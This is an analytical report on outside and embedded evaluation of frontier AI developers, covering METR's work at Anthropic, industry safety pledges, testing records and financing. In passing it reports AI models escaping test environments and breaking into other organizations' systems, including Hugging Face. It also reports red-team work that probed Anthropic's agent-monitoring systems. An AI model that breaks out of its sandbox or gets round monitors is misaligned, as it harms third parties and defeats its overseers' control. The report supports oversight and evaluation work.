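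Part of the obstacle was practical. According to one participant, Anthropic's engineers struggled to keep a model running for METR while rebuilding the systems that served it, and the contacts on both sides kept changing.

By 2025 outsiders were also reading developers' safety arguments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of a report arguing that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR saw both the full text and the redacted version, so it could judge whether the redactions kept anything important from the public.

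In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

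Outsiders also began to test developers' safeguards from inside the companies. According to METR's list of publications, *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. People from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later did the same at OpenAI.

The older kind of evaluation, testing a finished model just before release, may have become harder. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to do their work. Several groups often had to share one connection to the model and quickly hit its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on a company's "good side" because access is voluntary.

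### Who does the testing in system cards

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. This document describes the model's abilities, its risks and the tests behind those claims. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders.

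Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal, and outsiders did about 166, or roughly two per system card. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

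A developer can reasonably run most of its own tests, since its staff know the model best and can test it every week. The small number of outside evaluators is more worrying. If one evaluator has a blind spot, or one funder changes its priorities, several developers could be affected at once.

The mapping can't show how thorough each outside evaluation was, which could range from an afternoon of questions to a month of work. It also covers only what developers, evaluators and funders disclose, so it would miss an outside test that a developer left out of its system card and most work on models that are never released to the public.

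### What developers promised in autumn 2026

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit a team of embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the step immediately. The pledge did not set a number of evaluators, specify what they could publish, or give them any power if they found a broken commitment.

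The first agreement came on September 18. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would test its models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company "expects" to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, a forecast rather than a commitment. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

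Accenture also has a business interest in the model it will evaluate. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture to help companies adopt Claude, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. A damning report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture is probably too big to depend on Anthropic, but the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions rule out evaluators that do significant other business with the developer.

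OpenAI published its principles for third-party assessments the same month. They set out what assessors should examine, as Constantin reported, and allow time for fixes before publication. The principles make OpenAI's expectations clearer, but OpenAI can rewrite them. The most important terms are in its contracts with particular evaluators. For example, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that embedded evaluators are best placed to study.

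On September 29, the heads of six companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
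- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This resembles how a listed company checks its accounts, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and the text refers only vaguely to future laws. The outside auditor reports to the board committee, which is useful if the directors are willing to confront management, but customers and the public may never see the findings.

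Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls into those categories.

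Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and was in early talks with others. It said evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they evaluate or own shares in it. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

The White House accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the six companies had agreed to these:

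| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

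These promises are still voluntary, and they set no date by which an auditor must finish any work. Oddly, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. An AI auditor hired in December may therefore have to help write the criteria, whereas an accountant preparing a SOC 2 report starts with published ones. A company could also meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract for a very narrow review.

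### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the best public example so far of what deep access can produce. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't pay it.

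METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite unsure of this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's score on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

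METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the effects of the different causes are additive, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, and AI raised this to 2 times.

Outsiders could not have made this estimate from a finished model, because it depends on how the company works. Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

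The difference matters because a doubling in the pace of AI progress is one of the conditions that can trigger stricter commitments under Anthropic's policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

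Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. It opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

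That reason is plausible. Details of how Anthropic trains its models could help rivals catch up, and people who fear a race have their own reasons to keep them private. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so an outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered. They also make the result harder for readers to judge than redactions in a simple test would. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about how to combine it, so readers who doubt the 80 percent guess have little to check it against.

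A British parliamentary committee has asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, wrote in a letter dated December 4, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the company had declined to provide it because disclosing it publicly could help competitors. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11. The request is a fairly direct test of Anthropic's reason, since a confidential copy would pose much less risk of helping a competitor.

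Anthropic's power over what METR publishes has varied by engagement. It was greatest in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review that METR had agreed to before Anthropic announced the new terms. METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.1 under an older kind of agreement before the model's release.

| METR's publication | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text |
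|---|---|---|
| September 1, test of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mainly Anthropic's own test scores and answers, plus 10 business days of access to the model | Could edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| October 20, review on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
| November 5, study of research speed | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Could redact any non-public information, and redacted most of the best evidence |

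The lightest review was published without redactions, although Anthropic could have blocked it entirely, while most of the best evidence in the deepest review was redacted. We would expect this if redactions increase with access, because an evaluator who sees only a risk report has fewer secrets to reveal. A developer's redaction rate is therefore a poor measure of its openness unless readers also know how much the evaluator saw.

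### Is an evaluator inside the company a real check?

Apollo Research argues for embedding evaluators within AI developers because some risks arise before a model is released. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reported. Shortly before, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. Evaluators with access only to the finished product would have started work after the break-in.

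Apollo does this kind of work, so it gains if developers accept the argument. But the breach supports its main point about when harm can happen, and a longer test just before release wouldn't solve that problem.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it isn't independent enough, it has too few people, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote in mid-September, before Anthropic published the terms of METR's access, but those terms don't resolve any of the three complaints.

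METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR's refusal of payment doesn't address this, since evaluators can be lenient toward friends without being paid.

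METR's record partly answers this concern. METR said publicly that the evidence in Anthropic's February report was inadequate, and Anthropic still gave it deeper access afterward. METR also disclosed the redactions at the top of its November study. This is better evidence of candor than any formal rule about friendships. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in February, and agreed in November that the risk from the company's July models had been low. Nobody yet knows what either side would do if METR concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

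Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, suggests another way to deal with doubts about independence. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can see whether an evaluator was competent and whether it was too friendly to the company. They would still have to trust METR not to lie, but they would not have to trust its judgment on hard questions. Cotra also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that outside investigators should do original research instead of checking a company's claims.

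Cotra's proposal would largely answer Gyges, but six weeks later Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from fully following it. For the most sensitive questions, a second evaluator with the same access might work better. If two groups with different friends and funders saw the same hidden evidence and reached the same conclusion, readers would have more reason to believe it.

The complaint about staffing is partly out of date. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size. METR has since placed six people there, and it reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. It also has other developers to examine, so it won't spend all of a larger budget on evaluating Anthropic. The November study was close in length and access to the lower AI Assurance Levels, at which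 auditors would probably miss a deliberate deception.

Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal authority to order changes. METR can publish, complain or leave, but Anthropic can ignore all three. Comparing embedded evaluators to bank supervisors therefore overstates the evaluators' power unless governments give them similar authority.

Gyges goes further and says that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's plan to propose government support for evaluators, although a company can sincerely want a law and also benefit from looking supervised in the meantime. An evaluator without power can still be useful. METR couldn't make Anthropic change its August report, but the public now knows that the company's private estimate was closer to two than its public wording implied.

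### Did the incidents or the law cause the change?

Several pressures arrived at about the same time, the most visible being a run of security incidents in 2026. Besides OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident. Basu describes the White House accord as Washington's response to these failures, which is consistent with the accord's specific instruction that companies keep their models from hacking other systems.

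Incidents like these give a developer more reason to accept outside evaluation, even if it may have thought before that it had little to learn from outsiders. Finding flaws early becomes more valuable, and refusing help looks worse. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August, which also let OpenAI have someone else explain what had happened, much as Uber and Cruise brought in reviewers after their crashes.

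But the incidents can't have started the trend. METR had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in October 2025 and attacked the company's monitoring systems by March 2026. Its eleven-week study at Anthropic began about a month before Amodei's pledge and seven weeks before the accord, so neither caused it. The pledge and the accord more likely publicized a growing practice and drew in slower companies.

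European law had already made some outside evaluation hard to avoid. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act lets developers do the evaluations in-house, but companies that sign an accompanying code of practice agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

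In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3 percent of global annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This happened within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, so the dates alone can't show which had more influence on the developers' promises. EU law gives developers a reason to have outsiders test a model, but it doesn't require them to give METR desks, internal tools and months of interviews, so something else must explain why they promised that access.

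California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require outside evaluation, but it can make a developer's promise of it enforceable. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers have to follow the frameworks they publish, so a promise to admit embedded evaluators would be more binding there than in an essay or at a White House ceremony. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is a very small sum for a company that raises tens of billions of dollars.

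The threat of a federal law is harder to judge. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, so developers had little reason to fear new rules from the White House that autumn, but Congress was paying closer attention. A House committee heard from Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face about loss of control on September 15, and METR's president submitted written testimony to the Senate on September 30. A company that expects a law might sign a voluntary accord to show that no law is necessary, or to shape the law that follows. Amodei seems closer to the second motive, since he told reporters the accord was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility.

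Google, Nvidia and xAI also signed, although Mascellino connects the accord to incidents at three other companies. Meta signed too, despite having refused the European code. An invitation from the president can evidently bring in companies that weren't persuaded by an incident of their own or by a voluntary code, at least when the commitment is a page long and has no penalties.

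## Do differences in financing explain differences between AI developers?

The companies that signed the White House accord made the same promises but are financed differently. Google and Meta pay for AI out of advertising profits, OpenAI depends on investors, and xAI belongs to a rocket company. They also differ in how many outsiders they let test a model before release. If financing drives that choice, companies with similar finances should behave alike. The comparison also includes two Chinese developers. DeepSeek grew on money from its founder's hedge fund, and Z.ai is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

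### Anthropic's cash and its five kinds of shares

Anthropic is in no danger of running out of cash soon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the October prospectus, that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The November listing and a private share sale then raised another $107 billion.

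Whether Anthropic makes a profit depends on which costs are counted. It had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, mostly from businesses, and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. But Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites a Financial Times figure that includes the cost of paying staff in shares, and on that measure Anthropic lost $567 million. It has also committed to about $800 billion of computing, nearly 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can afford to delay a model by a month, but it has to keep growing to pay for that computing.

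Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the public can buy only one of them.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost none |
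| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few limited matters |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and NPR reports that the founders effectively control the other three seats. Outside shareholders can't outvote the founders. A strategic investor that wanted a faster release would mostly have to apply pressure through its contracts, because its shares carry almost no votes.

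Suppose an outside evaluator asks for two more months with a model and Anthropic's managers refuse. The trust's main power is to replace directors who side with the managers, and the new majority could then tell the chief executive to wait. Replacing directors takes time and would cause a very public fight, so the trust probably matters more as a threat than as a way to settle an argument over one test.

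The founders and shareholders can also abolish the trust if all seven co-founders and a majority of the voting shareholders agree. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over holding back a model for extra tests. Each founder has a stake worth more than $20 billion, and the employees together have about $232 billion. If a delay cut the share price by 10 percent, each founder would lose over $2 billion and the employees about $23 billion. The trustees would lose nothing, which is supposed to make them better judges of such a delay but might also make the founders and employees want to overrule them.

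In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees, many of whom stood to gain from a planned share sale, threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. This showed that a board with full legal control may not be able to use that control if most employees object, although the dispute wasn't about outside testing.

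### OpenAI needs investors much sooner

The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The company burned $8 billion in 2025 and in February forecast $25 billion for 2026, according to 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026). In December, OpenAI was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round, which would cover a little over five months at a burn rate of $45 billion a year.

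OpenAI's computing plans are about as large as Anthropic's, on less revenue. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts its commitments at $750 billion through 2030, about 19 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $10 billion. The plans also keep changing. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that OpenAI raised its computing target by more than 40 percent between two investor presentations five months apart.

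OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and in August it estimated its advertising revenue at about $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That is under 3 percent of the $35 billion in revenue OpenAI expects for 2026. Its president said in November that businesses now provide most of its revenue. OpenAI also has a form of mission-based control, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of the for-profit company.

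### Rich parents and smaller Chinese rivals

Neither Google nor Meta needs an investor's permission to spend another month on a test. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, and roughly three-quarters of its revenue came from advertising. At the start of 2026, it planned to spend $175–185 billion that year on data centers and other equipment. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its shareholder votes. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, almost entirely from advertising, and planned to spend $115–135 billion in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent of its votes.

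xAI lost a lot of money before it had a rich parent. It reportedly used $7.8 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025 and raised $20 billion in January 2026. SpaceX, which Elon Musk also controls, took it over the next month and went public in June. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, writes that xAI relies heavily on advertising placed in live conversations.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, built it with profits from the hedge fund High-Flyer and kept control. It publishes no full accounts, so outsiders can only guess how much cash it has. Z.ai raised about $560 million when it went public in January 2026. In the first half of 2025, it lost about $330 million on revenue of $27 million, which came mostly from businesses and public bodies in China. Its owners include its founders, venture investors and state-backed funds.

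| Company | Money | Computing | Main revenue | Control of the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $131 billion in cash before its listing; $107 billion raised since | About $800 billion committed | Businesses | Trust elects four directors; founders effectively control three seats |
| OpenAI | Burning $45 billion in 2026 | About $750 billion committed through 2030 | Businesses and subscribers | Nonprofit foundation |
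| Google | Parent's 2025 profit: $132 billion | $175–185 billion planned for 2026 | Advertising | Page and Brin |
| Meta | 2025 profit: $60 billion | $115–135 billion planned for 2026 | Advertising | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | $20 billion raised just before the takeover; now funded within SpaceX | No comparable figure | Advertising and subscriptions | Musk |
| DeepSeek | Founder's hedge fund; no full accounts | No comparable figure | Fees for using its models | Liang |
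| Z.ai | $560 million raised in its listing | No comparable figure | Businesses and public bodies | Founders and a mix of investors |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments cover several years, while the figures for Google and Meta cover one year of planned equipment spending, so readers can't use the computing column to rank the companies.

### Who tested their models?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains the fullest comparison of outside testing. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, collected evidence on each company's main model up to June 3, 2026. All the American developers have released newer models since then, so the table below describes the first half of 2026.

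| Company and model | Outsiders it named | Access before release | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Early versions, including the model's written reasoning; length not stated | Anthropic's summary; testers may publish after it reviews the text |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, and the US and UK government testing institutes | Version without training to refuse harmful requests; two to three weeks at most | Excerpts or summaries; testers need approval to publish results from this period |
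| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters off; two to three weeks at most | Google's own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and four others | Version without training to refuse; length not stated | Summaries in Meta's report; publication terms not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None | – | xAI's own test results |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None | – | No tests for dangerous capabilities |
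| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None; the company said it commissioned none | – | No tests for dangerous capabilities |

The number of firms Meta lists slightly overstates how much independent testing it had. Some of the eight helped it model threats and design experiments instead of running tests, and Meta had bought almost half of one of them, Scale AI, in 2025. The number is also weak evidence of how thorough each test was.

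The same count is unfair to Anthropic. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had, so it may have needed less new testing. METR had also been reviewing Anthropic's wider risk reports, and those reviews don't appear in a count of tests on one model.

Outsiders may have examined a model even if its row is empty. DeepSeek and Z.ai release open-weight models, which outsiders can test after release without asking permission. But DeepSeek can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so a flaw found then is much harder to fix.

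### How the safety index works

The institute's index is a second assessment of these companies, based on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Seven experts read the evidence, and each gave grades from A to F in the domains they knew about. They graded against fixed descriptions, so in principle every company could get an A, and they could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute turned their grades into numbers (4 for an A, 2 for a C, 0 for an F), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

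| Company | Risk assessment | Governance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | F | 0.88 |
| xAI | D- | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.47 |

The order roughly matches the record of outside testing, but the two are not independent, because that record is part of the evidence for the risk assessment grade. The overall score is also a poor guide to whether mission-based control leads to more testing, because one governance indicator is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Anthropic therefore gets credit for its trust whether or not the trust has ever affected a test. On risk assessment alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google got the same grade.

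Some other indicators measure agreement with the Future of Life Institute as much as safety. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organized, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be done safely. The experts also had to rely mostly on what companies disclose, and the institute admits that it can't always tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them.

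Even the leaders did badly on one of the strictest measures, which was whether a company had hired independent experts to check its own safety evaluations of these models. The institute found no such experts at any of the nine companies in the index.

### Four simple explanations

OpenAI burned the most cash but had one of the longest lists of testers, including both government institutes, so burning cash doesn't seem to make a company turn testers away. The amount of money a developer has evidently doesn't determine how many days testers get, either. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave any tester was between two and three weeks, the same range that Google reported, although Google's parent makes more than $130 billion a year.

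The order of events fits the theory slightly better. OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-5.5 widely when its outside tests finished, whereas Meta's outside tests finished before broad internal use. A company in a hurry might well start using a model before the outside results arrive. But this compares only two companies, and Anthropic and Google did not say when their tests finished.

Having a wealthy parent company doesn't reliably lead to outside testing either. Google and Meta named outside testers, but Alibaba Cloud, which belongs to one of China's largest technology companies, did not name any for its Qwen 3.5 Max model. DeepSeek also named none, although its founder could afford to wait and no venture fund was demanding a quick return. Patient funding makes it easier for a company to accept a delay, but someone there still has to want outside testing.

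Gadinis makes a more interesting argument about customers, contrasting Anthropic, whose clients include banks, insurers and drug companies that want predictable software, with xAI, which earns more when people keep chatting. SpaceX's prospectus described Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode as ways to give users more flexibility, but a bank seems unlikely to pay extra for either.

This contrast explains how the two products behave better than it explains who tests them. Of the three developers that depend on advertising, Google and Meta named outside testers and xAI didn't. Of those that sell mainly to businesses, Anthropic named one, but Z.ai and the French developer Mistral didn't. OpenAI is hard to classify because businesses began providing more than half of its revenue only recently, well after it released GPT-5.5. A business that worries about a model leaking its files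 may hardly care whether the model could help a stranger grow a virus.

Google and Meta allow outside testing without a trust or a nonprofit in charge, so mission-based control isn't necessary for it. But such control may affect how much access a company gives evaluators. The best-documented cases of embedded evaluators are at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies here with mission-based boards. Those boards also have some legal room to accept a costly test. Delaware's Court of Chancery held in July 2026 that directors of ordinary corporations, unlike those of public benefit corporations, must focus solely on shareholders' wealth, as Gadinis explains.

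Anthropic and OpenAI are the two American developers that have depended most on outside investors for AI alone, and both had models break into other organizations' systems in 2026. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation could explain why the companies let evaluators in, but so could their dependence on investors or the break-ins, and no company in the group has only one of the three. There is no known case in which the trust or the foundation made managers accept an outside test that they had refused.

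### When the same company's finances change

Comparing a company with its own past removes some of these problems, because its founders and culture mostly stay the same.

OpenAI's cash burn rose more than fivefold from 2025 to 2026. In that period, it agreed to let Apollo Research and Transluce work inside the company. Its overall grade in the index fell from C+ in winter 2025 to C in summer 2026, but it ranked first in risk assessment, partly for its range of outside testers. So a much higher burn rate did not stop OpenAI from giving outside evaluators access. It might have given them more access if it had had more cash, and its models were also becoming more dangerous, which gave it stronger reasons to seek help.

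xAI went the other way. After it joined SpaceX, its grade fell from D to F, and for the first time since the index's first edition it didn't answer the survey. That looks bad for the idea that a rich parent helps. But Grok 4.1 came out in November 2025, before the takeover, so its lack of outside testers tells us nothing about SpaceX's influence. Grok 4.5, which Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) list among the July releases in *AISN #77*, came too late for the index.

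Going public doesn't seem to have led Z.ai to use outside testers. It released GLM-5 about a month after it began trading in Hong Kong, and told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. A month is little time to change how a company releases models, so this is weak evidence about what shareholders will eventually demand. Anthropic listed too recently for us to judge the effect, and METR's study at the company began three months before the listing.

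Meta may be the most useful case, because its evaluation practices changed while its financing barely did. In both 2025 and 2026, it paid for AI from advertising profits and had the same controlling shareholder. The institute found that Meta was doing more outside and in-house evaluation than before, and raised its grade from D to D+. Meta had also hired new leaders for its AI work, stopped releasing its best model for anyone to download, and faced new laws in California and Europe. Any of these might explain the change in evaluation.

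### Governments and founders

Seven companies are far too few to settle the question. Four of them named outside testers, and there are 35 ways to choose four companies out of seven. Among 35 irrelevant features that each applied to four of the companies, such as the month of their founders' birthdays, on average one would match the testing record perfectly by chance. A pattern in a group this small shouldn't be believed without other evidence.

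Governments also push companies with very different finances in the same direction. In the summer of 2026 the American government directed Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and later asked OpenAI to limit an early release of GPT-5.6 so that officials could assess it. Neither Anthropic's cash nor OpenAI's cash burn kept the government from intervening. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would set up a regulator able to block dangerous models. An Illinois law will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. If such rules spread, developers' records on outside evaluation will look more alike however they are financed.

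Law doesn't explain the differences in the first half of 2026 very well either. xAI had accepted the European code's call for outside evaluators but named none for Grok 4.1, while Meta had refused the code and named eight firms.

The remaining explanation is the people in charge, who often chose both the financing and the testing. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety. They then created the trust, looked for investors who would accept it, and invited METR to test their models. If Anthropic is more open than its rivals, the founders' beliefs could have caused both the openness and the unusual share structure, and the structure might have very little effect by itself.

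Founders' statements about danger aren't a reliable guide, though. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, but his company's model card named no outside testers. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company for a long time and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. If outside evaluators still had as much access then, even when that access hurt the share price, it would be much better evidence for mission-based control than anything available now.

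## Do investors, insurers and business customers demand outside testing?

Founders who see little value in outside testing might still accept it if someone they depend on insisted. Investors can withhold money, insurers can refuse cover, and business customers can buy from a rival. This pressure made audits routine in fintech. Frontier AI developers face the same three groups, but so far these groups have mostly used their power to ask for things other than outside testing.

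### Company accounts before the law of 1934

The history of company accounts shows that investors can create demand for outside checks even when no law requires them. Until the 1930s, American law did not require most listed companies to have their accounts audited by outsiders. The economist George Benston found that outside accountants still audited 82 percent of 333 companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926, and 94 percent of 508 in 1934.

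Outside auditing took decades to spread among public companies. *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) examined the annual reports of 1,528 public companies, including some on smaller markets. Fewer than 30 percent had an auditor in 1900, and about 80 percent had one in 1933. The federal audit requirement of 1934 raised the share by at most 8 percentage points.

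The companies that never hired an auditor were larger, more profitable and more likely to pay dividends than the rest, and their shares were harder to trade. These companies probably had less need to sell new shares. Zhao, Li and Xu, in *Does Securities Regulation Matter?*, found that companies on the New York exchange that had not issued shares recently also tended to disclose less. Neither finding proves that needing money made companies more open, but both fit the theory that proof is worth most to a firm that has to raise capital.

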